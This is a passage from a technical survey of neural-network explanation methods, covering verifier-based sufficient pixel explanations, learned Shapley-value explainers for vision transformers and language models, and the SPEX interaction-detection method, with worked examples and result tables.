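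Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can outperform many complex attribution methods. In the example, two model calls are enough. This fits Moshkovitz and colleagues' argument that definitions should come before methods. However, a new question may need new model calls, whereas a list of scores at least appears to cover many questions at once.

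### Pixels that guarantee the prediction

One concrete question is which pixels are enough to secure a prediction. A set $S$ of pixels is a sufficient explanation of an image $x$ if holding those pixels fixed guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, whatever the other pixels do within a set range. In symbols,

$$\arg\max_j f_j(x_S;\, \tilde{x}_{\bar S}) = \arg\max_j f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \text{ with } |\tilde{x}_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

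where $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$, the pixels in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and all the others take theirs from $\tilde{x}$. The radius $\varepsilon$ limits how far each free pixel can move. Masking a pixel usually changes it much more than this, so the guarantee does not mean that the prediction would survive masking.

Sampling can't establish such a guarantee, because there are infinitely many ways to fill in the free pixels. A network verifier instead computes bounds that hold for all of them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46. If the second and third inputs stay fixed and the first varies from 0 to 1, the hidden neurons range over 3 to 5, 3 to 5 and 6 to 7. The score for class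 1 must then lie between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. The two score ranges don't overlap, so class 2 must win, and the two fixed inputs are a sufficient explanation.

If the ranges do overlap, this calculation is inconclusive because it ignores how the neurons' values depend on one another. An exact verifier then splits the problem into two cases for a ReLU neuron: its total is negative and it outputs zero, or its total is positive and it outputs that total unchanged. Each split can double the number of cases, and the problem is NP-complete.

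The whole image is always a sufficient explanation, though a useless one. To shrink it, a greedy algorithm takes one pixel at a time and uses the verifier to check whether the set would still be sufficient without it. If so, the algorithm removes the pixel permanently. Otherwise, the pixel stays. One pass is enough, because removing more pixels only makes the guarantee harder to meet, so a pixel that was needed earlier will still be needed at the end. The result is minimal, meaning no single pixel can be dropped, but it is not necessarily the smallest set, and it depends on the order in which the pixels are checked. In a test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues got explanations of 153 pixels on average when they started with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive, and 231 when they went through the image in order.

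This algorithm slows down as the input or the network grows. It needs one query per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit, and each query takes longer on a larger network.

### A smaller network first

Bassan and colleagues reduce the time per query by starting with a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly over the permitted inputs, then widen the output ranges to account for any changes the merging might cause. In the toy example, merging the three hidden neurons gives one neuron with a range of 3 to 7. The output range is now 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2. These ranges contain the original ones and still don't overlap, so the proof also holds for the original network. Unlike an ordinary surrogate, which can mislead in either direction, the smaller network can only err by including more pixels in the explanation than necessary.

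Suppose the algorithm now tries to free the second input as well. The merged network gives overlapping ranges of 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. The verifier looks for input values that change the class, and the algorithm tries them on the original network. If the class changes there too, the second input has to stay fixed. If not, the change may be a result of the merging, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the toy example, separating one neuron narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the third input alone is sufficient. The real algorithm starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at each refinement, up to the full network if necessary.

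They tested this on three image classifiers, using the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The parameter counts below follow from the published layer sizes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.4 million | 4.2 million | 0.6 million |
| Pixels per image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Radius $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
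| Mean time, full network only | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Mean time, starting small | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time saved | 41% | 36% | 56% |
| Time limit for the sizes below | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels kept, full network only | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels kept, starting small | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Given unlimited time, both procedures end with the same explanation. The explanations differ in size because the faster procedure had worked through more pixels when time ran out. Using a single small network throughout doesn't work as well. With 10% of the neurons, the MNIST explanations still had 507 pixels at the time limit, because many pixels were impossible to free on such a crude network.

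Parameter count is a poor guide to the difficulty. The GTSRB network has a seventh of the CIFAR-10 network's parameters, yet its explanations took almost nine times as long. The smaller radius for CIFAR-10 probably accounts for part of this, since smaller input changes leave fewer neurons whose activation state is uncertain.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the 256 levels a pixel can take in a stored image are about 0.004 apart. A radius of 0.01 lets a pixel move by up to two levels in either direction. A radius of 0.001 does not reach even the next level, so the CIFAR-10 guarantee covers no other image that could be stored in this format. Bassan and colleagues chose the smaller radius because they found that the CIFAR-10 network was not very robust. A larger radius gives a stronger guarantee but a larger explanation.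 In their MNIST tests, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. If the network is robust to every permitted change, however, the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation contains no pixels.

The proofs provide a guarantee that sampling can't. Anchors, a method that looks for sufficient sets by sampling, took about half a second per MNIST image, but only 25% of its sets passed the verifier's test. On GTSRB 17% passed, and on CIFAR-10 only 3%. Anchors aims for sets that nearly always preserve the prediction on sampled inputs, so a set that fails the verifier's worst-case test may still meet that goal.

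### The largest networks with proofs

As of 2026, the largest network with published explanations of this kind appears to be a seven-layer image classifier with 17.2 million parameters and 230,000 ReLU neurons. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explains the predictions of versions of this network on three MNIST images and three CIFAR-10 images. The networks came from robustness research and had been deliberately trained to be easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

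The FaVeX algorithm saves time by reusing work from one query to the next, including earlier near-misses in the search for an input that changes the class. It also changes what counts as an explanation. Verifiers need time limits, here 60 seconds per query, and earlier methods kept every pixel on which the verifier ran out of time. FaVeX divides the kept pixels into those for which it found a change of class and those that remain undecided. It also lets the undecided pixels vary in later queries, which makes changes of class easier to find.

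The MNIST explanations kept 457 of 784 pixels on average and took 1.2 hours each, while the CIFAR-10 explanations kept 733 of 1,024 and took 1.8 hours. The radii were much larger than Bassan and colleagues' (0.25 for MNIST and about 0.06 for CIFAR-10), so the guarantees are stronger. But a reader learns little from an explanation that covers 58% or 72% of the image, and nobody has proved that these sets are minimal. The pixels with a known change of class are fewer and more informative, at 207 per image on MNIST and 467 on CIFAR-10.

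Time limits also make running times understate the effect of network size. The verifier left 37% of the kept MNIST pixels undecided on a three-layer network and 55% on the seven-layer network, which has about ten times as many neurons, even though each explanation took seven times as long on the larger network.

Another way to save time is to free many pixels in one step. They can't just be checked separately, because two pixels may each be harmless alone but change the class together (an interaction). *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier's bounds to calculate the most each pixel could help each rival class. It frees pixels together only if their total for each rival stays within the network's lead over that rival. In the paper's example, the network leads one rival by 10 and another by 20, and three pixels could help those rivals by at most 2 and 8, 7 and 4,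 and 3 and 3. Freeing the first and third together is safe because the totals are 5 and 11. Adding the second would raise the first rival's total to 12, which is more than the lead of 10, so that pixel stays fixed for now. After each round, FAME recomputes the bounds and tries to free more pixels.

On a small traffic-sign classifier, FAME found explanations of 322 features in 7 seconds on average, while the earlier method VeriX+ took 185 seconds and kept 338. Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network, which is a network with skip connections. That network, ResNet-2B, is tiny compared with ResNet50, with only two residual blocks and a little over 100,000 parameters, yet exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's repeated rounds freed an average of 476 of 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes per image, but the average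 reported for the complete procedure was only 241. These explanations are sufficient but not provably minimal.

A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 4,000 times the size of the largest network here. FaVeX has also been tested only on feedforward ReLU networks that classify images. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban expect that text may require substantial changes to the method, because words can't change by a small continuous amount.

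Provable explanations are much easier to compute when the model is designed for verification. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) deals with networks that process each feature in a separate small network and add up the results. The number of verifier queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features, and each query concerns one of the small networks. However, these models can't represent interactions between features they process separately, such as the one between "not" and "bad". The method also doesn't help explain ordinary networks that are already in use.

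## Training a second network to produce Shapley values for a vision transformer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, showed how to train an explainer network to estimate Shapley values in one pass, without using any true Shapley values for training. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, applied the method to vision transformers, image classifiers that divide a picture into 196 patches. Their main classifier, ViT-Base, has about 86 million parameters, and KernelSHAP needed over 100,000 model calls per image to converge. Their explainer, ViT Shapley, takes about 10 milliseconds per image, and its scores for the correct class have a correlation of nearly 0.8 with KernelSHAP's converged estimates.

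### Removing patches from an image

A vision transformer represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. In each layer, attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

To remove a patch, Covert and colleagues set its attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. If a token gives four patches a weight of 1/4 each, removing one of them raises the other three to 1/3. Masking the patch in every layer gives the same output as running the network on the remaining patches alone, so no grey or black filler is needed.

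However, an ordinary classifier has not been trained on partial images. Covert and colleagues removed random patches in several ways and measured how much the predictions changed from those for the whole image. Most ways changed the predictions little when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. When more were missing, the predictions of classifiers without extra training diverged from those for the whole image. KernelSHAP often uses samples with far more than a quarter of the patches missing.

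Their remedy is to fine-tune a copy of the classifier on partial images. If $f$ is the original and $g$ the copy, with parameters $\beta$, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S;\beta)\big)\Big],$$

where $x_S$ is the image with only the patches in $S$ visible and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each image, the program draws the number of visible patches at random and then draws the patches. No labels are necessary, because the copy learns from the original's outputs.

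The best possible copy outputs the original model's average prediction over all images that contain the visible patches. Suppose only a piece of sky is visible, and the original predicts "parachute" with certainty for 60% of the images with that sky and something else for the rest. The copy should then give "parachute" a probability of 0.6. In effect, it fills the hidden patches with likely values and averages the predictions, but it needs only one model call per subset instead of one for each filled-in image.

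After fine-tuning, setting the missing patches to zero worked about as well as masking attention, so the fine-tuning seems to matter more than how the patches are removed.

### One regression for all images

KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for every image. Jethani and colleagues instead train one network to make the errors of all these regressions small at once. For an image $x$ and a class $y$, let $v_{xy}(S)$ be the copy's probability for $y$ when only the patches in $S$ are visible. The explainer, with parameters $\theta$, outputs a score $\phi_i$ for each patch, and training minimises

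$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_{xy}(S) - v_{xy}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

subject to the efficiency constraint

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i(x,y;\theta) = v_{xy}(N) - v_{xy}(\varnothing).$$

The program draws each subset $S$ with a probability proportional to its KernelSHAP weight. The exact Shapley values are the solution to KernelSHAP's regression, so they also minimize the loss here. A training step needs only the copy's outputs on a few masked images.

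The three-word review "not bad overall" illustrates this. Suppose an explainer gives each word a score of 0.10, which satisfies the constraint because the scores add up to 0.30. With only "bad" left in, the output falls by 0.36 from the empty review's 0.50, but the explainer predicts a rise of 0.10, so the squared error is 0.21. Averaged over the six partial reviews, the loss is 0.105. The exact Shapley values (0.29, −0.01 and 0.02) have a loss of 0.087, the lowest possible for scores with that total. Gradient descent can therefore move the explainer's scores towards the Shapley values without those values being computed first.

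The explainer's raw scores usually don't add up to the right total, so the program corrects them by adding the same amount to each. If three raw scores add up to 0.24 instead of 0.30, each one goes up by 0.02. Jethani and colleagues proved that this shift always brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values.

Covert and colleagues then proved a bound on the remaining error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\|_2 \le \sqrt{2H_{n-1}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}.$$

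The left side is the average distance between the estimated and exact lists of scores. $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and $H_{n-1}$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(n-1)$. In the example, $H_2$ is 1.5 and the excess loss is 0.0182, so the bound is 0.234, which is also the actual distance between the two lists. The bound is always exact for a single input, and it exceeds the average distance over many images only because the error varies between images. It grows slowly with the number of patches, since $2H_{n-1}$ is 11.7 for 196 patches.

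$\mathcal{L}^*$ is above zero whenever patches interact, and computing it requires the exact Shapley values. Without it, a loss of 0.10 could come from a perfect explainer or a poor one. The loss is therefore useful for choosing between two explainers, but not for measuring how accurate either one is.

Covert and colleagues built the explainer from the fine-tuned copy by replacing its output layer with an extra attention block and three more layers. The explainer outputs a score for every patch and every class. They trained it for 100 passes through the training images, using 32 subsets per image in each pass. Starting from an existing network worked better than training from scratch.

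### Results on photographs and X-rays

Covert and colleagues used three datasets: ImageNette (photographs of ten kinds of object), MURA (X-rays of bones and joints, labelled normal or abnormal) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog). They compared ViT Shapley with methods based on attention weights, gradients and masking. These included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network under modified rules, and RISE, which takes each patch and averages the model's output over the random masks that leave it visible. They used 2,000 masks per image for RISE.

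The table gives the average probability of the correct class during insertion tests (higher is better) and deletion tests (lower is better). The times are for explaining all ten ImageNette classes.

| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 | 1.2 s |
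| Attention, last layer | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 | 0.007 s |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 1.6 s |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 8.2 s |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.010 s |

The insertion scores on ImageNette are not very informative, since even a random order scored 0.951. The objects fill so much of the picture that a few patches are enough to recognise them. Deletion separates the methods better, and ViT Shapley clearly led on it for both datasets. On Pets, it led on deletion but only tied with RISE on insertion. The lead on ImageNette also held for ViT-Large, which has about 300 million parameters. There, ViT Shapley had a deletion score of 0.742, compared with 0.857 for the next best method.

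Some of ViT Shapley's lead may come from the set-up. Integrated gradients used only 10 steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20. More importantly, the deletion test handled missing patches with the same fine-tuned copy used to train ViT Shapley. Covert and colleagues therefore repeated a similar test, which tracks accuracy instead of probability, with a separately trained classifier, and ViT Shapley still came first.

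ViT Shapley did worse than several methods in another version of the test, which retrained a classifier on images with the important patches deleted. Covert and colleagues suspected that the shape of the deleted area revealed the object. When they retrained the classifier without information about each patch's position, accuracy again fell fastest with ViT Shapley when few patches were deleted. This supports their explanation, although they ran this test only after the unfavourable result.

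ViT Shapley is faster than running KernelSHAP to convergence, but less accurate. On 100 ImageNette images, its deletion score was 0.691, compared with 0.589 for converged KernelSHAP (lower is better). The explainer's correlation with the converged scores was also lower for incorrect classes, at nearly 0.7.

### When the training pays for itself

Training the explainer on two GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards took about 19 hours for ImageNette (38 GPU-hours) and 60 hours for MURA (120 GPU-hours). The number of images it must explain before it saves computing time overall depends on how accurate the alternative method has to be.

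KernelSHAP took 30 minutes to 2 hours per image to converge, or about 300,000 to 1.2 million calls, even with paired sampling, a speed-up that uses each subset together with its complement. Merely matching the explainer's accuracy took about 40,000 calls with paired sampling and 120,000 without. At the same speed, 40,000 calls take four minutes. If KernelSHAP ran on one card and behaves similarly on both datasets, the break-even points are:

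| Alternative to the explainer | ImageNette | MURA |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP run to convergence | 19 to 76 images | 60 to 240 images |
| KernelSHAP run to the explainer's accuracy | 570 images | 1,800 images |

The second row is the fairer comparison. The figures in both rows are slightly too low because they leave out the time for fine-tuning the copy, which Covert and colleagues don't report. Someone satisfied with RISE would need to explain about 17,000 ImageNette images before the explainer saved any time. An explainer also fits only one version of a model, so the count starts again after an update that changes the model's behaviour.

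KernelSHAP needs far fewer calls when a model has fewer features. On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, Jethani and colleagues found that it needed 1,200 to 2,000 calls to match FastSHAP's accuracy.

### Training on noisy estimates

The special loss is not essential. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran KernelSHAP briefly on each training image and trained an explainer to predict the resulting scores by ordinary regression. At 512 calls per image, those scores were very inaccurate, but the explainer's predictions were much closer to the true Shapley values than the scores it was trained on.

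This works because random errors cancel. If the label for an image is its true score plus noise that averages zero, the expected squared loss is

$$\text{loss on noisy labels} = \text{loss on true labels} + \text{variance of the noise}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the explainer, so the same explainer minimises both losses. Noise in the labels slows training but doesn't change what the explainer should learn. If the labels contain a systematic error, however, the explainer learns that too, so SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias, gave poor results.

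Covert and colleagues also compared the two approaches at equal compute on ImageNette. They either ran KernelSHAP with 2,440 calls per image, the default in the standard software for 196 features, or used 2,257 calls per image and spent the remaining 7.5% of the compute on training an explainer. The explainer's scores were more accurate for every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images. Training with FastSHAP's loss gave similar accuracy at equal compute.

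This makes the break-even calculation more favourable. Someone who needs explanations for a few hundred images can run KernelSHAP on all of them, train an explainer on the results and use its predictions instead. The training then removes noise with little extra compute. However, it is hard to know in advance how many calls per image will give the required accuracy.

### From image patches to words

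Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), includes experiments from a 2023 paper that tested learned explainers on text classifiers based on BERT, a language model about the same size as ViT-Base. On restaurant reviews, the word rankings from two KernelSHAP runs with 200 calls each had a correlation of only 0.16. With 8,000 calls, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took two minutes on an Nvidia A100 chip.

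FastSHAP didn't solve the problem. The table shows each method's rank correlation with reference scores, which come from averaging over 25 random orders of adding the words. Heyen and colleagues also used MNLI, a sentence-pair dataset.

| Method | MNLI | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 calls | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 calls | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| FastSHAP | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Explainer trained on reference scores | 0.42 | 0.61 |
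| A second set of reference scores | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Yang blames the failure on memory limits: the language models took up so much memory that training had to use small batches and only 32 masked versions of each text. But ViT Shapley also used 32 masked versions per image, so that number alone can't explain the failure. The small batches may have mattered more, because they make each training step noisier.

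The explainer trained on reference scores did better and took under 50 milliseconds per text, but labelling each training review took 184 seconds on one A100. Yang found that about 5,000 labelled reviews were enough for good results, and labelling that many takes more than ten days. The later results on noisy labels suggest that labels requiring much less compute might have worked too.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, use noisy labels to train an explainer for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They wanted to detect answers that come from habit instead of the picture, such as "yellow" for a banana that is visibly another colour. Their value function measures how far the visible features move the model towards the answer it would give from the text alone:

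$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_{\varnothing}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S).$$

$p_{\text{text}}$ is the distribution over answers without the image, and $p_S$ is the distribution with only the features in $S$ visible. The features are large blocks of the image and the words or word pieces of the question.

The Seq2SHAP explainer handles inputs of any length and is trained in two stages to save memory. The first stage runs the large model on 512 masked versions of each training input, then computes and stores KernelSHAP estimates. The second stage trains a small six-layer network on the stored estimates, without keeping the large model in memory. This network takes activations from a middle layer of the large model as input, so it doesn't have to learn to process images and text from scratch.

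Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues masked attention without fine-tuning a copy of the model. To check whether this was reasonable, they masked the whole image and compared the model's answers with its answers to a text-only input. The divergence was 0.37 with attention masking and between 1.38 and 3.27 with five alternatives, including black, grey and blurred images. Attention masking therefore came closest to leaving the image out, but was not equivalent to it.

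On Qwen3-VL-8B, Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per question, while KernelSHAP with 1,500 calls took 23 seconds. Their results had a correlation of 0.991 on questions like those in training and 0.989 on a dataset the explainer had not trained on. These correlations are for a single bias score per question, which combines the average for the text with the average for the image, so they aren't directly comparable to ViT Shapley's 0.8. Errors on individual words can cancel in such averages, and training directly rewarded the explainer for getting this score right.

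The task was also small. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues shrank most images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side, and a typical input had about 25 features. KernelSHAP with 200 calls reached a correlation of over 0.99 in 3.3 seconds. Most of the training data came from 9,000 questions, and processing their masked versions alone would take about 20 hours at the measured speed. The second network would have to produce about 3,100 explanations to save that much time over KernelSHAP with 1,500 calls, or about 23,000 if 200 calls are enough.

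One application did need the speed. For each of 374 questions the model had answered wrongly, a program tried 38 candidate instructions and kept the one with the lowest bias score. This corrected 113 answers, while a fixed neutral instruction corrected 7. With KernelSHAP at 1,500 calls, the scoring would have taken almost four days instead of about half an hour. But the questions had only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer made it right. The test doesn't show how many correct answers the same search would have made wrong.

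### Trusting the explainer

ViT Shapley's explainer is a second opaque network, at least as large as the classifier it explains, and nobody can follow how it arrives at a score. Its scores can still be checked, because Shapley values have a definition that doesn't depend on the explainer. Anyone with enough time can run KernelSHAP on a sample of inputs and measure the explainer's error, as Covert and colleagues did on 100 images. This check only covers inputs similar to the sample.

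The explainer can fail without warning on unfamiliar inputs. When KernelSHAP makes too few calls to the model, its scores differ between runs, so the user can see there is a problem. A trained explainer gives the same scores every time, even when they are wrong. Its scores also add up to the right total because the program shifts them to match, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate. On 32 test questions, Seq2SHAP's scores missed the total by about one part in ten million and KernelSHAP's missed it by 11%, even though KernelSHAP was the reference for accuracy.

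There is little evidence on how bad such failures are. Yang applied an explainer trained on restaurant reviews to film reviews and got a rank correlation of 0.50 with the reference scores, compared with 0.61 on restaurant reviews. The decline is mild, but the datasets are similar, since both consist of opinions in everyday English. Yang still advises against using explanations on a new kind of text without checking them.

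Combining the explainer's scores with a few real model calls is a partial safeguard. Doing this with two random orders of adding the words raised Yang's correlation on restaurant reviews from 0.61 to 0.64. Using two orders without the explainer gave 0.52.

The fine-tuned copy raises a more basic problem, because even exact Shapley values would describe the copy and not the original. Suppose a classifier recognises chainsaws only by the blade, and the blade and handle always appear together. If only the handle is visible, the copy will correctly predict a chainsaw, so the handle gets as much credit as the blade. Janzing and colleagues raise this objection to filling gaps with likely values. Jethani and colleagues accept the consequence because they want to measure the information a feature carries. But someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature needs to know what the original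 does.

The problem affects how to interpret ViT Shapley's results. Its explanations often highlight the background, such as the face of a man holding a fish or the sky behind a parachute. Covert and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies on such cues. Possibly only the copy relies on them, because it had to learn to guess the fish from the face when the fish was hidden.

Training the classifier on partial images from the start removes the need for a copy, so the explanation describes the model in use, although that model has also learned to infer what is missing. When Covert and colleagues trained a classifier this way on ImageNette, ViT Shapley again had the best deletion score, at 0.736 compared with 0.793 for RISE.

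## Finding interactions among a thousand words or sentences

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) finds groups of words or sentences that jointly affect a model's output, in texts with a thousand or more of them. Earlier methods rarely handled more than 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used up to 43,008 model calls per text. Three months later, most of the same researchers released ProxySPEX, which needs about a tenth as many calls. ProxySHAP, from another group in 2026, computes interaction scores more accurately from the same kind of data. None of the three needs a learned explainer, so they suit someone who wants to explain a single text. SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that only a few interactions matter. On the longest film reviews, the interactions SPEX found left 29% of the variation in the output unexplained.

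### One pair of words, four coefficients

Kang and colleagues give the example of a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which are hardly words of praise. Suppose the rest of the sentence stays in place and a classifier returns these (invented) probabilities that the review is positive:

| Words left in | Output |
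|---|---|
| neither | 0.60 |
| never | 0.20 |
| fails | 0.10 |
| never, fails | 0.90 |

Adding "never" lowers the output by 0.40 if "fails" is missing and raises it by 0.80 if "fails" is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.10 for "fails". As with "not bad", these averages hide the interaction. "Fails" looks like mild praise, although on its own it lowers the output by 0.50.

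A Fourier representation gives every group of words its own coefficient, including the pair. For a group $T$ among $n$ features, the coefficient is

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

An output counts as positive if $S$ contains an even number of the words in $T$, and as negative if it contains an odd number. For the two words this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
F(\varnothing) &= (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.90)/4 = 0.45\\
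F(\text{never}) &= (0.60 - 0.20 + 0.10 - 0.90)/4 = -0.10\\
F(\text{fails}) &= (0.60 + 0.20 - 0.10 - 0.90)/4 = -0.05\\
F(\text{never, fails}) &= (0.60 - 0.20 - 0.10 + 0.90)/4 = 0.30
\end{aligned}$$

The coefficient of the empty group is the average output. Among the other coefficients, the pair's is by far the largest. Counterintuitively, a negative coefficient for a single word means that keeping the word raises the output on average, by twice the coefficient's size. For example, outputs average 0.55 with "never" and 0.35 without it.

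The same signs turn the coefficients back into outputs:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

With both words kept, this is 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.90. The coefficients therefore contain all the information in the table, and a fixed formula converts them to Shapley values. Kang and colleagues chose this representation because small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients, while some other ways of recording interactions amplify the errors.

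### Too many groups to list

Twenty words form 1,350 groups of one to three words, and 1,000 words form about 167 million. If groups can have up to five words, 1,000 words form about 8 trillion. With $n$ features, the number of groups of up to $d$ features grows roughly as $n^d$, so a text ten times as long has about a thousand times as many groups of three.

Earlier interaction methods, such as Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, estimate a score for each of these groups. The benchmark that Kang and colleagues cite for such methods has no dataset with more than 20 features. In their own experiments, they could run these methods on up to 15 features for groups of four, 31 for groups of three and 63 for pairs.

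### Masks that make coefficients collide

SPEX avoids listing every coefficient by assuming that nearly all of them are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small groups of inputs (low degree). It then chooses masks that add many coefficients together in a known pattern and works out which coefficients are large.

Three words are enough to show the idea. Connect "never" to switch A, "fails" to switch B and "impress" to both. A word stays in the text if an odd number of its switches are on. The four switch settings give four masks, which keep no words, "never" and "impress", "fails" and "impress", or "never" and "fails". Applying the Fourier formula to these four outputs gives four sums of two coefficients each:

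| Sum | Coefficients it contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | the empty group; all three words |
| 2 | never; fails and impress |
| 3 | fails; never and impress |
| 4 | impress; never and fails |

If only a few of the eight coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. For example, if sum 4 is large, we can find out whether "impress" or the pair is responsible by running the four masks again with "impress" flipped, so that it is present where it was missing and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of flipped words, so the large coefficient belongs to "impress" if the sum changes sign and to the pair if it doesn't.

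In practice, SPEX uses eight switches, each connected to a random set of about half the words, which gives 256 masks and 256 sums. To identify the words in a group, it flips many words at once, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code called a BCH code. For groups of up to $t$ words in a text of $n$ words, about $t \log_2 n$ patterns are enough. Flipping one word at a time would also identify any group, but it would take 1,000 repetitions for a 1,000-word text.

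Error correction is needed because each sum also contains a huge number of small coefficients, which can make a sign wrong. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds if the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the group is at most $t$. With $t = 5$, the method can identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is right. In practice it does somewhat better, because the decoder treats values near zero as unreliable and tries more than one reading of them.

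Two large coefficients can still land in the same sum, so SPEX repeats the procedure with three different random wirings. Coefficients that share a sum in one wiring will usually be in separate sums in another. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum containing it, which may leave another as the only large one in a sum. It continues until it can't decode any more.

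With $C$ wirings and $b$ switches, the budget is roughly

$$\text{model calls} \approx C \cdot 2^b \cdot t \cdot \log_2 n.$$

For $C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$, that is about 25,500 calls for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000. The actual numbers are higher, 31,488 and 43,008, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and each wiring also needs a run with nothing flipped. Ten times as many features therefore require only 37% more calls. The program fixes all the masks in advance, so the calls can run in parallel, but tens of thousands of calls still take hours on a large model.

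### How well the surrogate predicts

The coefficients SPEX finds form a surrogate $\hat v$ that predicts the model's output for any mask. Kang and colleagues define its faithfulness as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat v(S) - v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(v(S) - \bar v\big)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In the two-word example, a surrogate with the average and the two single-word coefficients scores only 0.12. One with the average and the pair's coefficient scores 0.88.

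They estimated $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per text. Nearly all such masks remove about half the features, as with random subsets of image patches, so the score depends very little on nearly complete texts, which are more relevant to the original prediction.

The tests used three datasets. Sentiment has 160 film reviews, classified by DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. HotpotQA has questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP has questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic using information in a paragraph. Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, answered 100 questions from each of these two datasets. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two. For HotpotQA and DROP, the value function measured how likely Llama was to produce its original answer from the masked text.

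For Sentiment, it was the logit, the classifier's score before conversion to a probability. This choice affects which interactions exist. Suppose a logit starts at 0, and two words each raise it by 2 and together raise it by 4. The words don't interact on the logit scale, but they do on the probability scale, because the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one word and to 0.98 with both. The joint increase of 0.48 is much less than 0.76, the sum of the separate increases.

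The table shows average $R^2$ for texts of different lengths. The single-feature column gives the better score from LIME or Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but weight every subset equally. A dash means the text had too many features for the older interaction methods.

| Dataset | Features | SPEX | Best single-feature scores | Best older interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
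| Sentiment | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
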